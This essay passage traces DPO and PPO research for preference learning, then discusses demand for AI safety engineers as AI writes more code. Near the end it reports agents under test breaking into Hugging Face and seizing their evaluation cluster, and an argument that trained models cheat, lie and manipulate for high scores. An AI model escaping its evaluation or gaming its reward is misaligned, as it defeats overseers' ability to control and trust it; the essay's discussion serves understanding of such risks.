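Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The method, known as DPO, removed the need for much of the system that other groups were rebuilding.

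It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes an answer's probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Turning this around shows which reward r would make a given policy π the best one, with ρ again standing for the original model and β for the strength of the penalty:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + a term that depends only on x

Any policy therefore contains a reward model of its own. An answer has a high reward if the policy is more likely to write it than the original model was. The last term is practically impossible to calculate, because it requires adding up every answer the model could write. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the term cancels out. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, the loss is:

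loss = −log σ( β log( π(w|x) / ρ(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / ρ(l|x) ) )

The function σ(z) is 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. At the start, the policy is the same as the original model, so both ratios are 1 and the predicted chance that people prefer w to l is 50 percent. If β is 0.1 and training makes w 20 times as likely as before and l half as likely, the scores become about 0.30 and −0.07, and the prediction rises to 59 percent.

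Each comparison changes the policy in proportion to how wrong the policy's prediction is, just as it would change a reward model. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting and raised the probability of every preferred answer while lowering that of every rejected one, the model ended up repeating the word "when".

The program for the loss has fewer than ten lines. The method removes two of the four networks that the 2020 system trained or stored, as well as the need to write a million summaries during training:

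| Part of the 2020 system | With DPO |
|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Still needed |
| Supervised model to start from | Still needed |
| Frozen copy of the supervised model | Still needed |
| Reward model | Removed |
| Value function | Removed |
| Summaries written during training | Removed |
| Estimated memory at 6.7 billion parameters: 268 GB | 134 GB |

The estimates use the same assumptions as before. The answers never change, so an engineer could also calculate the frozen model's probabilities once in advance and save another 27 GB.

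DPO also removes the problems of 2019 that came from running labeling, reward-model training and policy training as a single system. But a program that swapped the preferred and rejected answers would still train the policy toward what labelers liked least while the original model kept its English fluent, much like the sign error that produced the obscene GPT-2.

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO, which they had barely tuned, on the comparisons that OpenAI had collected in 2020. They started from a public model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time.

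The comparison with PPO is the weak point of these tests. For the dialogue task, the researchers tried a public model trained with PPO but found no setting at which it beat an ordinary pretrained model of 2.8 billion parameters, so they used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO. Their results show that DPO beat the PPO that outsiders could easily get at the time, but not necessarily PPO done well.

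### When PPO does better

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, asked why ChatGPT and other leading products used PPO while DPO did best in academic tests. One reason was that academic versions of PPO lacked important settings. On a set of beginners' programming problems, a supervised model with 34 billion parameters solved 38.6 percent, given five attempts at each. Training it further with a basic version of PPO cut this to 18 percent.

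The researchers then added three changes, one at a time. Advantage normalization, which rescales PPO's estimates of how much better or worse than expected each output did, restored the score to 38.1 percent. Without it, PPO had appeared to make the model worse. A larger batch raised the score to 42.3 percent, and letting the reference model in the KL penalty slowly follow the policy raised it to 44.4 percent. Advantage normalization was already in OpenAI's 2019 code, and Hugging Face had listed it among its implementation details.

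Xu and colleagues also found a weakness in DPO's design. In one example, the original model writes answers A and B half the time each and never writes a third answer, C, and the only comparison shows that people prefer A to B. DPO's loss reaches its minimum as soon as the policy stops writing B, so a policy that writes A 10 percent of the time and C 90 percent has the same loss as one that always writes A. PPO can't produce a policy that writes C, because the KL penalty would be infinite.

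The example is a little unfair, since the proof behind DPO assumes that the original model gives every answer some probability. But the researchers found a milder version of the problem in a small simulation, where DPO raised the probability of an answer that no comparison covered from 0.11 to 0.23. The 2017 team had a related problem when their Pong agent trained only on early comparisons. If nobody judges the policy's current answers, neither method trains on direct evidence about them. PPO does generate new answers during training, though, and is penalized for those that stray from the original model.

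The mismatch between data and model had large effects. Xu and colleagues started from a model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on comparisons of other models' answers that favored the safe ones. With PPO, 99.5 percent of its answers were safe, but with DPO only 55.4 percent were. DPO's figure rose to 71.8 percent when they first fine-tuned the starting model on safe answers from the same dataset. Next, they had the model write new answers, compared them using a reward model, trained with DPO and repeated the process. After two rounds, the safety rate was as high as PPO's, though the answers were less helpful. This method needed both a reward model and newly written answers, which DPO had been designed to avoid.

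The gap was widest on difficult programming contests, where the supervised model had a 15.2 percent pass rate, PPO raised it to 22.4 percent and DPO cut it to zero. PPO's reward here came from running the programs on test cases, so the result is weak evidence about learning from human judgments.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller difference. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five sets of comparisons and scored the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO led by 0.7 points on average. It scored 1.3 to 2.9 points higher on reasoning, coding and safety, but 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. The choice of data mattered more. Across 14 sets of comparisons, the average score of models trained with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

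PPO's small lead over DPO came with more engineering and more risk. Ivison and colleagues wrote that DPO takes less computing, time and engineering effort than PPO, which generates answers during training and also trains a value model. When they applied PPO to a newer model with 8 billion parameters, the average score rose from 61.3 to 65.8. Adding mathematics and coding prompts to the same recipe lowered the average to 58.9, below the starting point. For a small team without a PPO specialist, DPO was probably the better choice, especially if the team's comparisons came from a model like the one it was training.

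### Public tools in 2025 and 2026

By 2024 much of the software that OpenAI's infrastructure staff had built for themselves had public equivalents. Hugging Face's summarization project used DeepSpeed, a library that splits a network's training across several GPUs. In the mode the team chose, it divides the gradients and Adam's averages among the GPUs, but each GPU keeps a full copy of the weights. At 16 bits per weight, four networks of 6.9 billion parameters take about 55 GB of an H100's 80 GB before any training data is stored. That is probably why the team moved the reward model and the frozen supervised model into the computer's main memory for its largest runs. TRL, a Hugging Face library, includes a ready-made implementation of DPO.

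Generating text still uses a GPU less fully than training does, because a model writes one token at a time. Newer open libraries such as OpenRLHF and verl can run generation in separate processes or on separate GPUs, but they then have to copy over the policy's new weights after each update so that the answers don't come from an old policy.

Researchers still choose between the two approaches largely on cost. *OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents to research a question over many steps, so each attempt is far longer than a summary. Its developers used DPO to avoid the high cost of online reinforcement learning. They had a supervised model make several attempts at each task, and a stronger language model scored them. Pairing the two best attempts with the two worst gave four comparisons per task, about 21,000 in all. This required no human judges and no GPUs to generate text while the policy trained.

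The drawback is much the same as in 2017. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which learning from the policy's own current output often worked better than learning from fixed data, though it argues for further work on fixed data. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains part of the trade-off. PPO estimates the reward from single samples, which is noisy, while DPO's loss avoids that noise and can use answers from any model. But a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward.

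DPO's lack of a separate reward model may also matter in itself. In Hugging Face's 2024 runs, the reward that DPO builds into the policy predicted people's choices less accurately than a separate reward model trained on the same comparisons, at all three sizes and from all four starting points. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) identified explicit reward modeling as a substantial factor in the gap between DPO-like methods and methods that keep generating new data. It proposes bringing back the reward model and training on its predicted probabilities instead of plain win-or-lose labels.

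Other researchers have simplified further. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews later variants, some of which also drop the frozen copy of the original model, leaving only the policy in memory. It criticizes all of them for treating people's preferences as a choice between two classes, good and bad.

One person can now do much of the work that OpenAI's seven-person team and its infrastructure staff did in 2020. The 2020 comparisons and Hugging Face's code and finished models are public, and a single learning rate replaces the original searches. Training a model of 6.7 billion parameters with DPO needs an estimated 134 GB of memory, and a machine with eight H100s has 640 GB. The person still has to pay for the machine or have an employer who owns one, as Huang's team did. They also have to tell a bug from bad luck, which can take several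 runs, as the two failed small models show.

Projects that use public software still need judges, and many now use language models instead of contractors like those OpenAI trained and supervised for thousands of hours. In Rafailov and colleagues' comparison of DPO and PPO summaries, GPT-4's choices matched people's 67 percent of the time, and people agreed with one another 65 percent of the time. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, the best results came from comparisons that a language model had made by scoring answers on several qualities separately. The worst came from the votes of volunteers on a public website where people choose between chatbots' answers. Training on those votes cut the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic answers.

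## 2025–2026: Demand for safety engineers when AI writes much of the code

When Andy Jones appealed for engineers in 2021, people still wrote nearly all of their own code. By 2026, AI was writing much of it. 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) summarizes lectures in which Paul Christiano, who helped design the 2017 experiment, predicted much faster progress in 2027 and 2028, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics. Safety organizations were still advertising engineering jobs, but people in the field disagreed about whether engineers were its greatest shortage.

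### What employers ask for

The best-known advice for engineers, from 80,000 Hours, hardly changed. In September 2025, the organization dated the advice's latest update to 2024 and listed Olsson's 2018 guide first among its highlighted articles on the subject. In August 2026, it still told strong programmers that they could apply for safety jobs immediately, and it still quoted the hiring tests that DeepMind and Jones had described several years earlier.

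Coding agents have probably weakened both hiring tests. These agents are language models that can run programs, read the results and try again without waiting for a person. Someone with an agent could probably reproduce a paper or improve a machine-learning library much faster, and with less of the understanding that employers were looking for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites CORE-Bench, a test in which an AI system gets a paper's code and data and has to confirm the results. Systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and almost always fifteen months later. The test is easier than Rahtz's reproduction of the 2017 experiment, since he had to write the code himself.

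Surveys of employers don't clearly show a shortage of engineers either. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey that Barnes and Todd carried out for 80,000 Hours. The 38 leaders who answered had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Engineers were not on the list. This is weak evidence against a shortage of engineers, because the survey covered the whole field, including policy work, and asked who was hardest to find, not who was most useful.

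MATS, a program that pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, asked technical employers more directly, interviewing 31 people for *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024). It sorted talent into Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an established line of research; Connectors, who invent new lines of research; and Amplifiers, who manage and communicate. Safety teams at the largest AI companies mainly wanted experienced Iterators to work through a backlog of experiments. Technical groups with fewer than ten staff wanted Iterators first and machine-learning engineers second, while groups of 10 to 30 put Amplifiers first. Iterators do much of what Olsson and Ziegler had called engineering in 2018, so demand for people who could build and run experiments was still strong.

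In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS. Technical employers still strongly preferred Iterators, but most expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. They also expected to need fewer people for junior technical jobs within two to five years. Teichman reported his impressions, not counts of answers, and MATS has an interest in the subject because it trains people for these jobs. A reader who asked how well the 2024 findings had held up was told that MATS had not formally checked.

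Teichman also found that the leading AI companies kept research and implementation jobs separate. Researchers explore new safety methods, while implementation engineers build the successful ones into products. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding or following instructions. This work takes senior engineering skills, which people usually learn over years in industry, and the companies rely heavily on engineers they already employ. The boundary that Jones thought was dissolving in 2021 seems to have survived, at least for work on products.

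Some vacancies also ask for long experience. Anthropic's *Software Engineer, Safeguards*, open in early 2026, offered $320,000 to $425,000 a year to someone with at least five to ten years in software, preferably in detecting spam, fraud or abuse. The engineer would build systems to detect misuse of Anthropic's models, send suspicious cases to analysts, and report patterns of abuse to researchers so that they could train the models to resist it. The listed requirements included Python and TypeScript, a language common in web development, but not a PhD or experience training neural networks.

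*Machine Learning Engineer*, a late-2026 notice on the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, is closer to what Jones wanted. Gray Swan, an AI security company, offered $160,000 to $257,000 for someone to build models for adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and improve its distributed machine-learning software. According to a note under the job description, AI wrote the description. The board also listed related vacancies for an engineer to test models at White Circle and a researcher at OpenAI to study whether people can monitor a model's written reasoning.

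These are only a few jobs, but together with Teichman's interviews they suggest how the demand has changed:

| | 2018 | 2021 | 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Labeling websites, reinforcement-learning experiments | Software for training very large models | Detecting misuse, testing models, building safety methods into products |
| Usual evidence of skill | Passing a Google software-engineering interview | Improving a major machine-learning library within weeks | Years of experience, or praise from a researcher the employer trusts |
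| Route for a newcomer | A few months of study | A few months of study, given the mathematics | A fellowship in which employers can watch the person work |

### How much of the engineering AI does

Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude models wrote a few percent of the code the company merged into its main software. By May 2026, according to Anthropic, they wrote more than 80 percent. (The Decoder's headline was *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.) In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

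Claude also does well on experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic tests each new model by having it make a small training program run as fast as possible without failing its correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

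In another experiment, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters for learning from human judgments because people may one day have to judge systems more capable than themselves. Results were measured on a scale from 0 percent, if the stronger model did no better than its weak supervisor, to 100 percent, if it did as well as it would have after training on correct answers. For example, if the supervisor scored 60 on a test and the model trained on correct answers scored 90, a result of 23 percent would mean a score of about 67, and 97 percent would mean about 89.

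Two human researchers reached 23 percent in about a week. The agents reached 97 percent with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

| What Anthropic reported | Result | Who or what judged it |
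|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote, May 2026 | More than 80% | Anthropic's records |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks, May 2026 | 76%, up 50 points in six months | Claude |
| Researchers' output with Mythos Preview, March 2026 | 4 times as much (median) | 130 employees, judging themselves |
| Speed-up of a small training program, April 2026 | About 52 times | A timer and fixed correctness checks |
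| Gap closed in the supervision experiment | 97% | Scoring rules that people had written |

All of these figures come from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and in one case Claude was also the judge. The estimate of fourfold output is the least reliable. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and, according to The Decoder, cited research showing that developers tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up.

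That research came from METR, a non-profit that tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. METR (2026) also reviewed the AI research section of a risk report that Anthropic published that February. The report relied partly on a staff survey about using the company's models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample, its vague answer categories and the way Anthropic framed it, and because people are bad at answering such questions accurately. The last objection also applies to the March poll in the table, which was a separate survey.

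METR later spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to data that almost no one outside had seen. According to 80,000 Hours, METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving twice as fast as the year before, largely because AI was doing the work. This is the strongest outside support for Anthropic's account, though Anthropic redacted much of the report, so readers can't check all of the reasoning. It is fairly safe to conclude that AI now writes most of Anthropic's code and can carry out well-defined experiments. How much this speeds up a whole research project is much less certain, and no comparable figures exist for a small safety group with less computing power.

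### Is judgment the new limit?

Anthropic concludes that the remaining human advantage is research taste, the sense of which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Teichman's interviewees also called research taste perhaps the most essential skill, and the hardest to teach. If agents can now do most of the work within an established research program, Olsson and Ziegler's 2018 advice to join one as an engineer is harder to defend.

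In SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026), Todd argued more generally that the only durable career move is to keep shifting to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear. That is sensible, but it's hard to do if the bottleneck changes faster than a person can train.

The importance of judgment depends on how much of research is engineering. In 2018 Ziegler guessed about three quarters. If AI did all of that instantly, a researcher would get four times as much done, because the remaining quarter would take as long as before. Anthropic's employees estimated about the same gain. If both estimates were right, AI would already have removed nearly all the engineering time. Anthropic describes direction-setting as a single-digit percentage of the work. If it were 5 percent, automating the rest could multiply output by 20. Neither Ziegler's figure nor Anthropic's comes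 from a measurement, and the difference between them greatly affects how far automation can go before a shortage of judgment limits it.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told Wiblin that even a superhuman coder would generate ideas only within coding, which is one part of AI research. He compared this to chip design, where engineers switched from drawing circuits by hand to design software without setting off explosive growth. He also expected the first automated AI researchers to be expensive and inefficient, so the change would take years rather than months. A safety group with a small computing budget might therefore still need human engineers after the large companies need fewer of them.

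Judgment may not stay a human advantage either. Anthropic found 129 moments in its researchers' work with Claude Code where the researcher took a wrong turn before getting back on track. It showed each model only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude that knew how the session ended then compared the model's choice with the researcher's. The best model's suggestion was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent of the time by April 2026.

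The test covered only moments when the researchers had made mistakes, so it does not show that Claude has better judgment than they do. Someone who reviewed only a chess champion's blunders could often suggest a better move. The improvement over five months is more informative, because every model was tested on the same moments, but a different judge might have scored the models differently.

### The shortage of managers and founders

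Teichman's interviewees described a shortage of senior people, not of applicants. A senior researcher can supervise only so many juniors, so organizations hire people who need little supervision and rely on references from people they trust. Automation makes this worse for beginners, because a senior engineer who can hand a well-defined task to an agent has less reason to teach a junior engineer to do it. Delegating these tasks to agents also removes some of the work through which Ziegler and others learned the field.

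Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025) that the field gives researchers more status than the people who start organizations and training programs, and that advisers such as 80,000 Hours reinforce this by featuring researchers. Applications to MATS were growing faster than the number of people working in the field, which rose by about 25 percent a year. Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. At 25 percent a year, it would grow only about sixfold. Tenfold growth would require about 33 percent a year, and hundredfold growth about 78 percent.

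Kidd admitted that many of his claims lacked support and that he had a conflict of interest as a founder. MATS's acceptance rate, which fell from 33 percent in summer 2022 to 4.3 percent in summer 2025, does suggest that there are plenty of applicants. It doesn't show how many of the rejected applicants could have done good work.

One critic replied that the field's best-known founders were those of OpenAI, Anthropic and arguably DeepMind, the companies building the most advanced AI. The critic also expected that young people urged to start a safety organization would often end up selling training exercises to those same companies. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such startups that came out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organizations that promoted safety. Another commenter thought people could easily overestimate the benefits of bringing in newcomers, because newcomers tend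 to drift toward easier problems that don't matter.

Luke Muehlhauser, who directs grants for AI governance at the funder Coefficient Giving, agreed with Kidd that founders were scarce. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in 2026, he said philanthropists would back many new projects but nobody was willing to build them. He wanted separate organizations to test whether AI systems lie or pursue hidden goals, to track whether people can still understand the systems' reasoning, and to investigate accidents. These organizations would need engineers to build and run the tests. The shortage of founders may therefore leave some good engineers with nowhere to work, and it isn't evidence that the field needs fewer of them.

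There is also tension within 80,000 Hours' own advice. Its career review still sends newcomers to the leading AI companies to learn empirical research. In another of its 2026 posts, Wiblin urged staff at AI companies to reconsider whether their jobs were the best use of their time. He thought that helping to make AI more capable looked worse than before, that they were needed less and less for purely commercial work, and that there were new opportunities outside the companies. The advice is for different people, but a programmer who joined a company on the review's advice might soon be one of the people Wiblin was addressing.

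### More code to check

Others expect automation to make experienced engineers matter more. Teichman's interviewees said that senior engineers used coding agents far better than junior ones, because they noticed when the code was badly designed and told the agent how to fix it. Junior engineers, they said, often accepted the agent's code and built tangled programs that someone had to rewrite. These are hiring managers' impressions rather than a controlled comparison, but they fit Jones's view that much of great engineering is tacit skill.

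The amount of code also supports this view. If an engineer merges eight times as much code and the number of bugs per line halves, the total still quadruples. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. Many of its staff thought Claude's code had been worse than human code in late 2025 and was about as good by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed. One employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they have "no idea what I've been up to anymore".

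The strongest counterargument is that agents need less supervision than they used to. Anthropic says that for a year its staff have corrected Claude or taken over from it less and less often, even on the hardest tasks. Claude also reviews code. If this continues, AI could take over checking too, and the demand for senior engineers could be temporary.

AI agents have also given engineers a new job, building test systems that the agents can't tamper with. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and took over the computing cluster that was running their evaluation. Christiano argued that present training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalize the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. The boat in CoastRunners was an earlier, smaller case of the same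 problem.

Some areas of AI safety have few engineers for AI to replace. Tom Milton runs Amodo Design, a British company that makes prototype tools for checking what AI chips are doing. Countries would need such tools to verify a treaty limiting AI training. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Milton estimated that only about 50 engineers in the world work on the problem, though he would benefit from more funding for it. Faster coding won't speed up some of the work, because engineers have to design the hardware and have it manufactured, and both sides of a treaty would then have to attack it and come to trust it.

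### Would an agent have caught the reversed reward?

In 2019, a bug that reversed a sign caused GPT-2 to be trained overnight to write obscene text, and nobody at OpenAI noticed until the run had finished. Anthropic's results are encouraging for some kinds of bugs, but they don't include a test of this kind of bug.

Its best example of debugging began when a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of an estimated two to three days. But everyone already knew that those jobs were failing, whereas the 2019 run didn't crash, so there was no incident to give an agent.

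Code review is more relevant, because a reviewer could spot a reversed sign before a run starts. Anthropic examined past failures of its claude.ai website and estimated that an automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. This is a real improvement, because skilled engineers had missed these bugs, but Anthropic did not report how often the reviewer raised false alarms. The bugs were also in a website, where users soon notice a fault, rather than in the mathematics of a training run.

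An agent could probably also have caught the reversed reward by reading the policy's output during the night, since the fault was easy to see for anyone who looked. A language model told to read a few samples every ten minutes and stop the run if they looked wrong would have needed no special understanding of reinforcement learning. This is a guess, since nobody has tested such a system on that bug, but the task is much easier than finding the faulty line of code.

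The other silent failures would have been harder to catch. The only sign of Rahtz's missing normalization was a reinforcement-learning agent that failed to learn, which often happens even without a bug. Hugging Face's engineers traced the difference in the Adam algorithm by comparing their program with OpenAI's original. A coding agent can run such comparisons with little effort, but only if someone asks for them or the agent does so unprompted.

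The summaries that copied their sources are the hardest case, because the code worked as intended and the labelers approved the result. A language model judge would also approve them if it shared the labelers' preference for copied sentences. To catch the failure, someone had to read the summaries and decide that they were not what the project was meant to produce.
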